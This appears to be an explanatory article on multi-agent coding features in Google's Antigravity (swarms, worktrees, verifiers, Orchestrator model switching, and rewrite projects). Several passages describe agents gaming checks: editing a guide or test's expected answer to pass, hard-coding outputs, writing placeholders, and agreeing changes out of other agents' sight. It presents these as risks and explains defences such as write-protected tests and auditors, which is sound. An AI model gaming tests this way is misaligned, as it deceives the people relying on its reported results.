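The workers can edit files in one shared workspace, or each can have its own worktree. A shared workspace is simpler, and every worker sees the newest version of each file immediately. But workers that share one can interfere with each other, and *One Trunk, Many Branches* (Hoppe, 2026) adds that nobody knows afterward which agent made which change.

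Suppose all the parser tests start failing, and four workers have saved files in the past minute. Each may look for a mistake in its own code, and three of them will be wasting their time. One may even change code that was correct.

In another example, from *Maximize Git Efficiency with Parallel Agents and Worktrees* (Adron, 2026), one agent is halfway through editing a file when a second agent switches the whole folder to a different Git branch (a separate line of changes). The first agent is now working among files that differ from the ones it read.

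Worktrees prevent both problems. They share the repository's history, according to *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* in the docs for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This lets workers exchange finished code. When @cli has a working command, it saves a commit, a snapshot of its files, in that history. @cli-tests can then bring the commit into its own worktree without the half-finished edits @cli makes afterwards.

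Antigravity used worktrees for agents well before /swarm. In May, version 2.0 began automatically giving every subagent its own worktree, according to mcp.directory. The site considers this one of the release's most important engineering features because each agent gets an independent set of files that will "merge cleanly at the end".

That is too optimistic, since incompatible edits still conflict at the merge. Worktrees also have costs of their own. Irwin (2026), in *Escaping the tyranny of worktrees*, lists several:

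- Git doesn't know when an agent has finished with a worktree, so a person or another tool has to delete it.
- Git normally allows a branch to be open in only one worktree at a time, which complicates merging.
- Each worktree may need its own copy of the libraries the program uses, the files produced by building it, its settings and its database.

The drawbacks are real, although Irwin had a reason to emphasise them when writing for Delta, a product with its own replacement for Git worktrees. If a project's libraries take up 2 gigabytes, six worktrees with full copies need 12. Sharing a database saves space but brings back some of the interference between workers. For instance, one worker's tests may delete a customer record that another's tests are about to read.

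Many agents can still share one workspace if they take turns making writes that could collide. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (rulestack, 2026) describes a session on 10 November in which 79 subagents ran over about two hours, using two locks to queue these writes. To take a lock, an agent used mkdir, a command that creates a folder. Only one program can create a folder with a given name, so the agent that succeeds can go ahead while the others wait for it to remove the folder.

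This is one user's account of a different product, but it shows that worktrees aren't the only option. Locks protect only the operations their designer thought of, so an agent that waits its turn to save a file may still have read another file that was only half changed.

A shared workspace therefore suits workers that mainly read, or that write separate documents. Worktrees are better when several workers change code that has to run together. The coordinator in the example gives each of the six workers its own worktree.

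### Messages on the board

The workers now have separate files, so they use the board to learn about each other's decisions. A member can address another member by name, a group by its name, or the whole swarm with @all.

@parser soon posts: "@cli @api-tests Each run has three fields: date, distance_km and seconds." This settles the interface. Without the post, @cli might have assumed that the parser gives times in minutes. A 10-kilometre run in 55:54 takes 3,354 seconds. If @cli treated that number as minutes, the tool would show a pace of about 335 minutes per kilometre instead of 5:35.

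Workers can't send each other private messages. If @parser and @cli could privately agree to replace seconds with minutes, their code would still work together, but @api-tests would keep checking for seconds and report failures that nobody else understood. When they agree on the board instead, @api-tests can see the change, and so can the user, a verifier, or a worker that joins later.

The drawback is that an open board fills up with posts, and each one a member reads lengthens its conversation, so every later step uses more quota. If @parser posts its progress after every edit, the other members may use quota reading updates that don't affect them. A useful post contains a decision, a question or a result that another member needs.

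A member with nothing to do goes to sleep, meaning it stops making model calls, and wakes when a post mentions it. In the example, @cli-tests plans its tests and then sleeps because there is no command to run yet. An hour later @cli posts: "@cli-tests The pace command is ready. It's in my latest commit." @cli-tests wakes, brings the commit into its worktree and starts testing.

*Subagents, Hooks, Scheduled Tasks, Agent Management, Voice, and Much More*, a post about Antigravity's features, describes a background task that checks on ordinary subagents at intervals and ends when all of them have finished. That is enough when the main agent only needs a set of reports. In a swarm, by contrast, @cli-tests can start as soon as @cli is ready, even if @docs has hours of work left.

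Because a mention wakes an agent, it also matters which agents a message mentions. If the coordinator uses @all to announce a change in the guide's title, it may wake nine agents, and each will make at least one model call to find out that it has nothing to do. But if @parser changes a field without mentioning @cli, @cli may stay asleep or keep using the old field.

An agent may not respond to a correct mention immediately, because its model can read new text only when Antigravity calls the model. If @cli has just started a ten-minute test run, it may not react to a post until the run ends, and by then it will have tested code that it has to change.

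### Merging, checking and repairing the code

In the example, the coordinator combines the six branches. Git compares each branch with the version it started from to find what changed. If @parser changed one file and @cli another, Git includes both changes. If both changed the same lines, the coordinator has to choose one version or write a new one.

Merge order can make conflicts easier to understand. The coordinator starts with the parser because most of the other code depends on it. It then merges the sample logs and parser tests, then the command and its tests, and finally the guide. If the tests pass after the second merge and fail after the third, the third merge is the place to start looking for the cause.

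A merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program, because Git only compares text. If @parser had changed seconds to minutes in its own file while @cli still expected seconds, Git would have merged both files without reporting a conflict. So someone has to test the combined program, even if every worker has already tested its own piece.

Verifiers inspect the workers' changes and run tests. A verifier has an advantage over a worker that checks its own code, because the verifier didn't write it. But it may still share the worker's mistaken assumptions, particularly if both use the same model. Running the program is a stronger check than reading the code, since the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment of the code.

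The reported ratio of verifiers to workers makes sense as a way to keep changes from queuing for checks. Suppose each worker finishes a change every 30 minutes and each check takes 10 minutes. Six workers produce 12 changes an hour, and one verifier can check six. Two verifiers can keep up only if nothing goes wrong. A third would leave time for second checks after repairs but would use more quota. If checks took only two minutes, one verifier could handle all six workers.

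In the example, the merged program passes all 48 of its tests. A verifier then follows the guide as a new user would, running each command and comparing its output with the guide's. For a half marathon, which @docs wrote as "21.1 km, 1:45", the guide gives a pace of 4:59 per kilometre, but the program prints 0:05.

The verifier posts: "@parser @docs Check failed. The guide expects 4:59 per km for 21.1 km in 1:45. The program prints 0:05. All 48 tests pass."

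The two workers interpreted the time differently. @docs used it for one hour and 45 minutes, as many runners would. @parser had worked only from times like 55:54, so it treated two numbers as minutes and seconds, which gave the runner a half marathon time of 105 seconds. The tests didn't catch this because @api-tests had worked from the same kind of example as @parser.

Both workers have followed their briefs, so the coordinator has to settle the question. It posts: "@parser @docs @api-tests Two numbers mean minutes and seconds. Runs of an hour or more need three, as in 1:45:00."

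@docs corrects the guide. @parser keeps its reading of 1:45 but adds a warning for any run of at least a kilometre that is faster than two minutes per kilometre, a pace no runner can manage. The warning is useful because the runner may write 1:45 in the log, as @docs did in the guide. @api-tests adds one test for the three-number form and one for the warning. Each worker saves a commit, and the coordinator merges them.

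The verifier now runs all 50 tests, because a repair can break something that worked before. It also repeats the command from the guide with 1:45:00. The program prints 4:59, and the check passes.

@docs could have passed more easily by changing the expected pace in the guide from 4:59 to 0:05, so that the guide agreed with the program. A verifier that only compared the two would have accepted this. To reject it, the verifier has to consider what the runner asked for and notice that nobody can run a kilometre in five seconds.

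The check also depended on luck. If @docs had chosen a 10-kilometre run for the guide, the verifier would have found no mismatch, and the runner would have discovered the problem when the first half marathon appeared in the log. A verifier can catch such a gap only if the tests, the guide or its own experiments include a case that exposes it. The coordinator could have avoided this gap by asking the runner at the start how the log records long runs.

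### When the team stalls

Sleeping saves quota, but it can also stall the whole team. Suppose @cli posts "Should the warning appear above the pace or below it?" and sleeps until someone answers. The post mentions nobody, so nobody wakes. @cli-tests is waiting for @cli, @docs needs the final output for the guide, and the verifiers have nothing to check. The job would never finish, even though every agent is behaving sensibly.

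The monitor watches the team's progress and acts when the work stalls. In the example, it detects that nobody has posted or changed a file for some time, although three pieces are unfinished. It finds the unanswered question and posts: "@parser @cli is waiting for an answer about the warning." @parser wakes and replies, and the others can continue.

In Google's earlier agent teams, the Sentinel restarted an agent that seemed stuck. Restarting @cli would probably not have helped here. The new agent might have read the board, found the same question unanswered and gone to sleep too.

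Other stalls need more than a reminder. @docs may be waiting for @cli to decide on the wording of the warning, while @cli is waiting to copy it from the guide. If the monitor wakes both, each may answer that it is still waiting for the other. The coordinator then has to give the decision to one of them. If a worker needs a password that only the user has, or the user's approval for a command, the agents can't solve the problem by messaging each other.

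A monitor can also act too early. Some builds and tests take an hour, during which a worker may have nothing to post. A monitor that requests an update every five minutes interrupts the worker and wastes quota, but one that waits two hours between checks can leave a stalled swarm idle for that long.

### Which model the workers use

A worker presumably uses the model selected in the conversation that started the swarm, unless someone changes it. If that model is Carbon, the person running the swarm would pay for Google's strongest model to write both the parser and a few sample logs.

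A waiting worker can reportedly switch to another model. Models keep no memory between calls, and everything the worker has learned is in its conversation, its files and the board, so Antigravity can continue the same conversation with a different model.

After the switch, the new model can't use the text that Google's servers cached for the old one. If @docs has built up a 60,000-token conversation, its first call to the new model has to process all of it again. That hardly matters if @docs has a hundred steps left, but the switch may not be worth making if only two remain. The new model may also be weaker, which is a small risk for @docs but a larger one for @parser, because four other workers build on @parser's results.

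### Why a swarm uses quota so quickly

A swarm uses quota quickly mainly because many agents call the model at the same time. They also repeat some work, since each agent needs instructions and has to read part of the project. The coordinator, verifiers and monitor add calls that a single agent wouldn't need.

But a swarm doesn't necessarily use ten times as much quota in total as one agent. Suppose a job takes a single agent 240 model calls. The conversation starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and project files, and each call adds 1,000. In a swarm, the six workers split those calls, making 40 each. For simplicity, assume the other four members also make 40 calls each and all ten start with 20,000 tokens.

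| | One agent | Swarm of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 240 | 400 |
| Average text sent per call | about 140,000 tokens | about 40,000 tokens |
| Total text sent, including repeats | about 33.5 million tokens | about 15.8 million tokens |
| New text | about 260,000 tokens | about 600,000 tokens |

The swarm makes two-thirds more calls and handles more than twice as much new text. But it sends less than half as much text overall, because Antigravity resends ten short conversations instead of one long one. Most of the resent text would come from the cache, so the effect on quota depends on how heavily Google counts cached text.

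A swarm can use quota faster than a single agent. If all ten members are busy, it makes ten calls in the time a single agent makes one. Based on the figures in the table, it sends nearly three times as much text per minute, and the ratio would be ten if the conversations were equally long. A user who starts a swarm in the morning could therefore reach the quota limit that afternoon, even if a single agent would have used the same amount over several days.

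The calculation favors the swarm because it assumes the work divides perfectly. In practice, two workers may read the same files, a failed check leads to extra calls, and board posts make every conversation longer. On a small job, the reading alone outweighs any saving. A 12-step task would take one agent about 32,000 tokens of new text, while ten agents would need 200,000 just to start.

A worker pauses when its quota runs out. Its edits can stay in its worktree, so the pause needn't destroy any work. But if @parser pauses halfway through a repair, a verifier that tests its latest files may report a fault that @parser was about to fix. The verifier can avoid this by testing only commits, as long as workers commit at sensible points.

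How much a pause matters depends on which worker pauses. If @samples pauses near the end, the other workers may barely be affected. If @parser pauses before posting its field names, @cli and @api-tests can only guess at the interface, and @cli-tests and @docs have to wait for @cli.

Moving a paused worker to another model may let it resume if that model has quota left. Antigravity apparently has a separate quota for Claude models, which users mentioned in complaints in early December. Switching from Carbon to Claude might therefore help when switching between two Gemini models doesn't. If only one worker can continue, @parser is a sensible choice because its progress lets others resume once they have quota too.

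## Orchestrator, Hydrogen and Neon, from 12 November 2026

Two days after announcing /swarm, Google released Orchestrator, an option for jobs that don't need a team of agents. It appears in Antigravity's model menu as "Orchestrator (Carbon)". The user works with one agent in one conversation, but Antigravity runs some of the agent's steps on Carbon and others on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model released the same day.

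Google added it because running several agents on a top model at every step of everyday work uses a lot of time and quota. Most of those steps are simple. After an agent changes the text on a button, for instance, it has to run the tests again, and a stronger model won't run them any better. If each of 40 such steps takes ten seconds longer on the stronger model, the user waits almost seven extra minutes.

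### Why choosing a model once can fail

A common way to save money is a static model router. As Google describes it, the router estimates a task's difficulty from the first prompt, then gives the whole task to the cheapest model that should be able to do it. This works well for short requests, because little can change between the prompt and the answer. Google argues that it fails on longer tasks, whose difficulty varies from stage to stage and often becomes clear only during the work.

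Suppose the runner from the earlier example asks an agent to import runs from a sports watch into the training log. The request looks easy, so a router picks a cheap model. But the watch stores every start time in universal time, and the runner lives in New York. A run at 8 p.m. on 3 November therefore appears in the log as 1 a.m. on 4 November.

The model subtracts five hours, which fixes that run. Then a test fails because a run scheduled for 7 a.m. in July now starts at 6 a.m. In summer, New York is only four hours behind universal time. The model changes the five to a four, which fixes the July run but breaks the November one again. The task turns out to be harder than the prompt suggested, but the router has already assigned it.

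A router can also choose too strong a model. "Find out why the app crashes for some customers" sounds difficult, but the cause may be a misspelt file name that the agent finds at its third step. The expensive model then does the rest of the work, correcting the name and running the tests.

Older versions of Antigravity had no automatic way out of this either. According to Google's *Models*, a documentation page from the time of Gemini 3 Pro, the agent kept the same model until it had finished all its steps for the user's message, even if the user picked another model in the meantime. A user who saw the agent going wrong could cancel the run or wait.

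### How Orchestrator switches models

Orchestrator can change models in the middle of a trajectory, and it can do so in both directions. The fullest description comes from a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *Google Antigravity推Orchestrator 實現AI模型動態切換*. Carbon investigates and plans, and Hydrogen edits the code and tests it. If Hydrogen gets stuck, Carbon takes over again, examines the problem and corrects the plan. With the watch, this might go as follows:

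1. Carbon reads the training-log program and a few lines of the watch's file. All of them are from November, so it plans to subtract five hours from every start time.
2. Hydrogen writes the import code, runs it on the whole file and finds that the July runs are an hour early.
3. Hydrogen changes the five to a four, and the November runs fail. It changes the number back, and the July runs fail.
4. Carbon returns, reads both failures together and recognises summer time. It changes the plan so that the program looks up the time-zone rules for New York instead of subtracting a fixed number.
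5. Hydrogen makes the change and runs the tests again, and they pass.

Carbon made two decisions here, and Hydrogen did most of the editing and testing. Carbon's first plan was wrong, so a strong model at the start wasn't enough. Carbon helped when it returned because by then the conversation contained evidence that hadn't existed when it wrote the plan.

### What triggers a switch, and what the next model receives

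葉's report doesn't give a rule for deciding when Hydrogen is stuck. Antigravity could count failed tests, look for edits that undo earlier ones, or let Hydrogen request help. None of these is fully reliable. Three failed tests in a row may be normal progress on a difficult bug, and a weak model may not request help when it needs it.

Loop detection would be valuable in Antigravity. 黄 (2026), in *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a user whose agent spent an hour or two searching and repeating steps over a change of a few lines, until the user stopped it. The article doesn't connect this complaint with Orchestrator.

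Some mistakes cause no failures. If the runner's file had contained only November runs, Hydrogen could have subtracted five hours, passed every test and finished. Nothing would have looked stuck, so Carbon might never have returned, and the runner would have found wrong start times the following summer.

It is also unclear what the next model receives. Google describes the switching as happening within a single trajectory, which suggests that the new model continues from the same history. Antigravity could send that history in full, which is safer, or as a summary, which takes less compute to process. But if the summary contained only "time conversion fails", Carbon would have no record that Hydrogen had already tried both four and five hours.

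Hydrogen can take in a million tokens at once, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with 1M-token context and Antigravity Orchestrator* (2026). However, 黄 reports that on 17 November an AI Ultra subscriber published a test in which Gemini 4 models in Antigravity could lose the beginning of a conversation, without warning, once it passed about 128,000 tokens. This fault would be particularly bad for Orchestrator because Carbon's plan comes near the beginning, so it would be among the first things to disappear, and Hydrogen would carry on without it. The test is one user's work, though the user published the steps for repeating it.

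### Hydrogen's role and price

Kavukcuoglu introduced Hydrogen as Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows". A companion post for developers, Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), recommends it for low-cost coding and debugging, which make up most of its work in Orchestrator.

Hydrogen is much better at this than Google's previous light model. AlternativeTo reports that Hydrogen scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of terminal tasks for agents, against 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It can therefore finish many jobs without Carbon's help, but it fails more than four in ten of the benchmark's tasks.

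Hydrogen costs developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. It was 25% cheaper than Carbon in November and has been 62.5% cheaper since Carbon's introductory price ended on 1 December. Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026) gives the same prices for Hydrogen and adds that developers can try it on a free tier.

黄 reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Carbon's output speed at about 57 tokens per second. Google promotes Hydrogen as the faster model, but AlternativeTo's article gives no comparable figure for it.

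The example below shows what mixing the two models might cost. Suppose the watch import uses 200,000 tokens of new input, 50,000 tokens of output and 10 million tokens of cache reads, with Carbon doing a fifth of the work and Hydrogen the rest. Assume cached text costs 5% of the normal input price, as it does for Gemini 4 Neon.

Switching adds to the cost, since the next model can't reuse the cached text. In the example, Hydrogen first takes over after 50,000 tokens, Carbon returns at 100,000 and Hydrogen resumes at 120,000. The example assumes the worst case, in which each switch makes the next model process the whole conversation as new input.

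| Model | At November prices | At December prices |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon for every step | $1.90 | $3.80 |
| Carbon and Hydrogen, with one return to Carbon | about $1.98 | about $2.56 |
| Hydrogen for every step | about $1.43 | about $1.43 |

At December prices the mixture saves about a third. At November prices it costs slightly more than Carbon alone, because the cost of processing the conversation again outweighs the small saving per token. Each extra switch also reduces the benefit. With four returns to Carbon like the one in the example, the mixture would cost more than Carbon alone even in December, so switching too early to save time wastes money.

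These are developer prices. Someone using Orchestrator uses quota instead, though the two may be closely linked. A user in the forum discussion *AG & Gemini Cuota on PRO Plan* quoted a notice in which Google said all Gemini models would share one limit, "drawn down as per API pricing". The notice is older than Gemini 4, but if the rule still applies, a step on Hydrogen uses less quota for the same reason that it costs developers less.

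### Google's test result

Google says Orchestrator uses 24% less quota and finishes 19% faster. 葉, who takes these figures from a report by Unite.ai, says they come from Terminal-Bench 4.1. The quota saving would let a subscriber do about 32% more work with the same allowance. The speed figure is a little ambiguous, since a job that took 100 minutes would take 81 if the time fell by 19%, or 84 if the speed rose by 19%.

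The baseline matters more than this ambiguity, and neither news report identifies it clearly. AlternativeTo doesn't name one. 葉 compares Orchestrator with "traditional methods", and earlier in the same report uses "traditional" for static routing. But Google's most obvious comparison would be with Carbon running every step. A saving over that baseline would be unsurprising, since Orchestrator gives some of Carbon's work to a cheaper model. Beating a good static router by 24% would be more impressive, because the router would already send some tasks to Hydrogen.

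The prices are a reason to be cautious about the reported 24% saving. When Google published the figures, Hydrogen cost three-quarters as much per token as Carbon. If quota followed those prices and the number of tokens stayed the same, a run entirely on Hydrogen would have saved only 25%. Orchestrator still used Carbon to plan, so it could hardly have saved 24% under those conditions. Google may have calculated quota from Carbon's full price, in which case moving about 38% of the work to Hydrogen would be enough. Orchestrator may also have needed fewer tokens, or Google may have compared it with something other than a single Carbon agent.

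Neither report says whether Orchestrator solved as many tasks as the baseline, so we can't tell how much of the reduction in quota use is a real gain in efficiency. For example, if Carbon alone used 100 units of quota on a set of tasks and solved 80 of them, it would use 1.25 units per solved task. If Orchestrator used 76 units on the same set but solved only 60, it would use 24% less quota in total but slightly more per solved task, about 1.27 units.

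The benchmark also differs from the everyday work Google had in mind. Its tasks have fixed instructions and automatic checks, while a developer may change the request halfway through or reject code that passes its tests. Orchestrator might save more in such sessions than it did on the benchmark if most steps are routine, or less if each new request sends the work back to Carbon.

### One trajectory or many agents

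Orchestrator changes which model does the next step, while a swarm's coordinator divides a job among agents that may all use the same model. Orchestrator and /swarm are easy to confuse, partly because "orchestrator" would also be a good name for the coordinator.

| | Orchestrator | /swarm |
|---|---|---|
| How the user starts it | Picks it in the model menu | Types a command |
| What it divides | The steps of one trajectory, between two models | The parts of a project, among several agents |
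| How the work proceeds | One step after another | Several parts at the same time |
| How information passes on | Through the trajectory's history | Through the board, briefs and files |
| What Google recommends it for | Everyday features and debugging | Massive projects across several worktrees |
| Who could use it at first | AI Ultra subscribers | Reportedly AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |

For the watch import, Orchestrator is the better fit. The time-zone rule affects the import code, the tests and the way the log displays a run, so the agent has to settle it before doing most of the other work. Extra workers would mainly wait. If the runner wanted imports from 30 kinds of watch, each with its own file format, a swarm could develop many of them at once, while Orchestrator would have to work through all 30 in turn, however well it chose its models.

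The tools also catch different mistakes. Carbon returns when Hydrogen has trouble, so it may never see code that passes its tests but is wrong. A verifier in a swarm inspects a worker's changes even when the worker has had no trouble, though it might still overlook the July runs. Orchestrator users can get some of the same protection by asking for a separate review at the end.

It isn't clear whether /swarm can run on Orchestrator. 葉 presents them as separate tools and doesn't mention using them together. The combination is plausible, because Orchestrator is a model option and /swarm is a command. If workers use the model selected in the main conversation, a user might be able to select Orchestrator before typing /swarm, and each worker would then switch between Carbon and Hydrogen in its own trajectory. No reliable source confirms that Antigravity allows this.

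According to 葉, developers can also mix models by using the Antigravity SDK, the kit for building agents, to assign a model to each agent by hand. For example, a developer could give Carbon to an agent that designs a database and Hydrogen to five agents that write routine tests for it. The developer then knows in advance which model will do each job and roughly what the job will cost.

But assigning models by hand has the same weakness as a static router if the developer never changes the assignment. For example, if one of the five test-writing agents discovers a serious flaw in the database, Hydrogen will have to deal with it unless the developer's program has a rule for passing the discovery to Carbon.

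### What Neon added

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, six days after Orchestrator. TrustList lists it in Antigravity for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, so people on the cheaper plan got another strong Gemini 4 model besides Argon. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, twice as much as Hydrogen. That was 50% more than Carbon cost in November, but Carbon's price rose on 1 December, and Neon now costs 25% less.

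Neon may be close enough to Carbon to replace it in much programming work. 黄 reports that Artificial Analysis gave Neon 61 points on its general intelligence index, slightly more than Carbon, and ranked it first on its index for coding agents. Impress Watch, however, reported Neon as second to Carbon. Google still recommends Carbon for the hardest and longest tasks.

Neon is also faster. Artificial Analysis measured about 110 tokens per second, nearly twice Carbon's rate. Google claims that Neon finishes tasks three times as fast as Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). That would probably require Neon to write fewer tokens as well as write them faster. 黄 reports a smaller saving claimed by Google, 32% per task at Neon's default reasoning level. The two figures may come from different tests or settings.

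In Antigravity, Google suggests having Neon plan the work and several Hydrogen subagents carry out the parts. As in Orchestrator, a stronger model plans and a lighter one does the routine work. But each Hydrogen subagent has its own trajectory and reports back to the main agent, while Orchestrator switches models within one trajectory. The subagents can work at the same time, so this arrangement is somewhere between Orchestrator and a swarm.

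Subagents repeat some of each other's reading, which brings back some of the cost that Orchestrator was meant to avoid. They also may not stop when they finish. 黄 mentions an AI Ultra subscriber who reported that 16 subagents still appeared as running long after they had finished their work, and kept using quota.

No reliable source shows that Orchestrator can use Neon. Google introduced Orchestrator as an option that pairs Hydrogen with its strongest models for long tasks, "including Gemini 4 Carbon". That wording and the "(Carbon)" in the menu allow for other versions, and 葉 reports that Google expected to support more models and subscription plans later. Copes still lists Orchestrator among Antigravity's model options in early December, almost two weeks after Neon's release, but neither Copes nor 葉 says that it works with Neon. Google also describes Neon working with Hydrogen subagents,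 which is easily mistaken for Orchestrator supporting Neon.

The Robotics plugin for Antigravity has caused similar confusion. *Google Adds Gemini 4 Neon With Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 58 Score* (Hunt, 2026) names Neon in its headline, but the plugin it describes uses Hydrogen and is unrelated to Neon. The plugin widens Hydrogen's role in Antigravity. It can install the software for a robot arm, find its camera, calibrate the arm and run test motions in about ten minutes.

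### Losing control over the choice of model

Orchestrator chooses the model for each step, which saves users effort but takes the choice away from them. *Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen Turns Model Choice Into a Routing Decision* (Smith, 2026) advises software teams to weigh the promised savings against the growing importance of controlling such decisions.

This control has practical uses. If the watch import fails because Carbon made a bad plan, the runner should explain the task better, but if Hydrogen carried out a good plan badly, a stronger model for the editing might be enough. A company may also have approved only certain models for sensitive code. And a team that wants to know whether its agents are improving needs to know which model did the work, since a change in the mix of models could look like a change in quality.

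Some Antigravity users distrusted the model menu before Orchestrator existed. In the forum discussion *PSA*, one user wrote that Gemini Flash had answered for more than ten hours while Claude Opus was selected. As evidence, the user said that the Gemini quota kept falling and that the model "confessed" when asked. The quota is the better evidence, but the discussion also gives a simpler explanation for it. Antigravity often uses Flash for subagents, for example in browser tasks, so Claude could have been running the main conversation while Flash handled the subagent tasks.

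An AI Ultra subscriber raised the same doubt in another discussion, *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*. All of Antigravity's Claude options gave April 2024 as the latest date in their training data, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, through Anthropic's own tool, gave January 2025. One of the Antigravity models then answered that it did not know the result of the 2024 US election, but gave the correct electoral votes in the same reply. The test is weak because models are often wrong about their own training, as that contradiction shows, and because the same model can answer differently when a tool gives it different instructions.

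Neither discussion proves that Antigravity used the wrong model, but both show how hard this is for a user to check. With Orchestrator, the model is supposed to change automatically, so a falling quota or an odd answer reveals even less. Labeling each step with the model that produced it would settle most of these doubts. Users who want to be certain of the main agent's model can select Carbon or Hydrogen directly, but they lose automatic switching.

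## Google's results of 13 November 2026 and when dividing work helps

The best evidence on agent teams in Antigravity is about /teamwork and /boost, not /swarm. On 13 November 2026, three days after announcing /swarm, Google published results from mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine learning. In one project, a team of agents translated most of an operating-system kernel into another programming language in two weeks. Google also reported that for some kinds of code, splitting the work among agents gives worse results than working in successive rounds.

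Both findings are relevant to anyone considering a swarm, but neither comes from testing one. A /teamwork project may run for days and relies heavily on automatic checks, while a swarm is organized differently, with named workers, a board and verifiers.

### How falsifiers decide whether an attempt worked

In /teamwork, several agents try solutions at the same time, and automatic checks determine which ones work. Cornelißen reports that Google calls these checks "falsifiers". A falsifier can be a test suite, a simulator, the proof checker Lean, or the hardware counters in a processor, which count events such as completed instructions and help show why a program is slow.

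The name suits most of these checks because they can prove an attempt wrong but not right. One failed test shows a fault in the program or the test, but a program that passes a thousand tests may still fail on the next input. Lean is different because a proof that passes its check is correct, though a person still has to make sure that the statement written in Lean is the one the mathematicians wanted to prove.

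A good falsifier makes it worthwhile to attempt a problem several times. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success. Five independent attempts then have an 83% chance of producing at least one correct solution, and the falsifier can pick it out. Without a falsifier, the user has five answers and no easy way to tell which, if any, is right. The real gain is probably smaller, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

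None of this works if the agents can change the falsifier. In the running-pace example, the quickest way to pass the failed test was to change its expected answer from 9:00 to 8:60. Cornelißen recommends write-protecting the test files, or at least making any change to them stand out during review, and says this works with any coding agent.

Write protection doesn't stop an agent from writing code that returns "9:00" for that one run. The Auditor in Google's earlier teams looked for this kind of fake, so a team needs both write protection and an auditor.

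Google also gives each agent only the files and tools it needs for its part of the job. According to Cornelißen, this is meant to keep agents from losing track of the context on tasks that last several days. The limit could also protect the falsifiers, since an agent without access to the tests can't edit them.

### The rewrite pattern

Converting an existing program to another programming language is a good job for agents with falsifiers, because the program should behave the same afterwards and the old tests still apply. With a new feature, someone first has to decide what the feature should do and write tests for it.

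Google calls its set procedure for such conversions "Rewrite". The agents convert a module (one part of the program) only when the modules it depends on already compile in the new language. Compiling translates code into a form the computer can run, and it fails if the code breaks the language's rules. The agents then check their work against the original test suite, which they are not allowed to change.

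Suppose a program has ten modules. Six need nothing from the others, three use those six, and the last uses those three. If each module takes an agent a day to convert, one agent needs ten days. Six agents can convert the first six modules on Monday, three of them can convert the next three on Tuesday, and one can convert the last on Wednesday. A seventh agent wouldn't save any time.

The order also removes a reason to write placeholder code. If an agent started with the last module, the three modules it uses wouldn't exist in the new language yet. The agent could get its code to compile by writing placeholders for them, such as a function that always returns zero. It then couldn't test its code against the real modules, and the placeholders might still be there at the end.

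A dependency that compiles may still give wrong results, and every module built on it will inherit the mistake unless a test catches it. Some programs have modules that depend on each other in a circle, so none of them can be converted first. The agents would have to convert those modules together, or someone would have to separate them beforehand.

Customers couldn't use the rewrite pattern when Google described it. Cornelißen reports that /teamwork and /boost were available with Gemini 4 models from that day, but the pattern was only "soon to be available". Customers could still ask a team to convert a program, but they would have to set the order and protect the tests themselves.

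### The Zircon kernel

Zircon is the kernel of Fuchsia, a Google operating system. About a quarter of Zircon was already in Rust, and the rest in C++. C++ allows memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, which attackers can often exploit. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors.

Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon converted the remaining C++ into about 800,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. Cornelißen reports that the new code boots on ARM hardware and passes all of the kernel's unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately.

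That is about 57,000 lines a day. At 300 lines an hour, reading all of the code would take almost 2,700 hours, which is full-time work for about 33 people over the two weeks. Unless Google assigned that many reviewers, confidence in the new kernel rests mostly on the automatic checks.

Unit tests are weakest where parts of a program interact. A kernel shares memory and processor time among many programs at once, so it can easily have race conditions like the one that sold the same pair of shoes twice. Each function may pass its own test while two together corrupt a file. Booting is a useful extra check because it needs many parts to work together, but it lasts a few seconds, and a kernel may have to run for months.

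The gain in security is also hard to judge from the number of lines. Rust lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe", which switches off some of the compiler's protection, and kernels need such sections to control hardware directly. If the agents carried many C++ habits into unsafe sections, the new kernel would keep some of the old risks. The number of unsafe sections before and after human revision would be a better measure of security than the total number of lines.

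### The libgav1 video decoder

The second project had a stricter check. The agents, again on Argon, rewrote libgav1, a decoder that turns compressed video in the AV1 format into the pictures on the screen. The new version is about 170,000 lines of Rust, and its output is identical to the original's, bit for bit. This is easy to check because any AV1 video can serve as a test.

The first version was correct but ran at a quarter of the original's speed. On a device where the original decoded 60 frames a second, the new one would have decoded 15, which is too slow for smooth playback. The agents had met the requirement to produce the same pictures, but they didn't yet have a speed target.

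The agents then received a speed target and profiling tools, which measure where a program spends its time. The final version was 20 to 30% faster than the original. Some of that gain may not come from Rust, since the agents might also have made the old decoder faster with the same tools and target.

The slow first version shows that agents can satisfy every falsifier and still produce something nobody wants, because falsifiers cover only what someone thought to measure. A comparison of pictures also wouldn't detect that a decoder used too much memory or drained a phone's battery.

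A smaller Google project used another method, differential fuzzing, to find overlooked cases. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's security team replaced old C code in giflib, a GIF-processing library. Differential fuzzing means generating many unusual or damaged inputs, feeding each one to both versions of a program, and looking for differences. It can find cases that nobody considered when writing the original tests.

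The new giflib code ran as fast as the old, but InfoQ reports that the translations needed continuing human oversight. Comparing the two versions is difficult partly because they shouldn't always behave identically. If the old library reads past the end of a damaged image, the new one should reject the image, and someone has to recognise that difference as an improvement.

### A proof, the human experts and the missing costs

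Mathematics has the most reliable way to detect errors. Google says the agents' work on Knuth's Cycles Conjecture in August involved proofs of more than 40 pages. One false step in a proof that long can ruin everything after it, and a human reader may need weeks to find it. The proof assistant Lean can check every step, so length matters much less than it does with 800,000 lines of kernel code.

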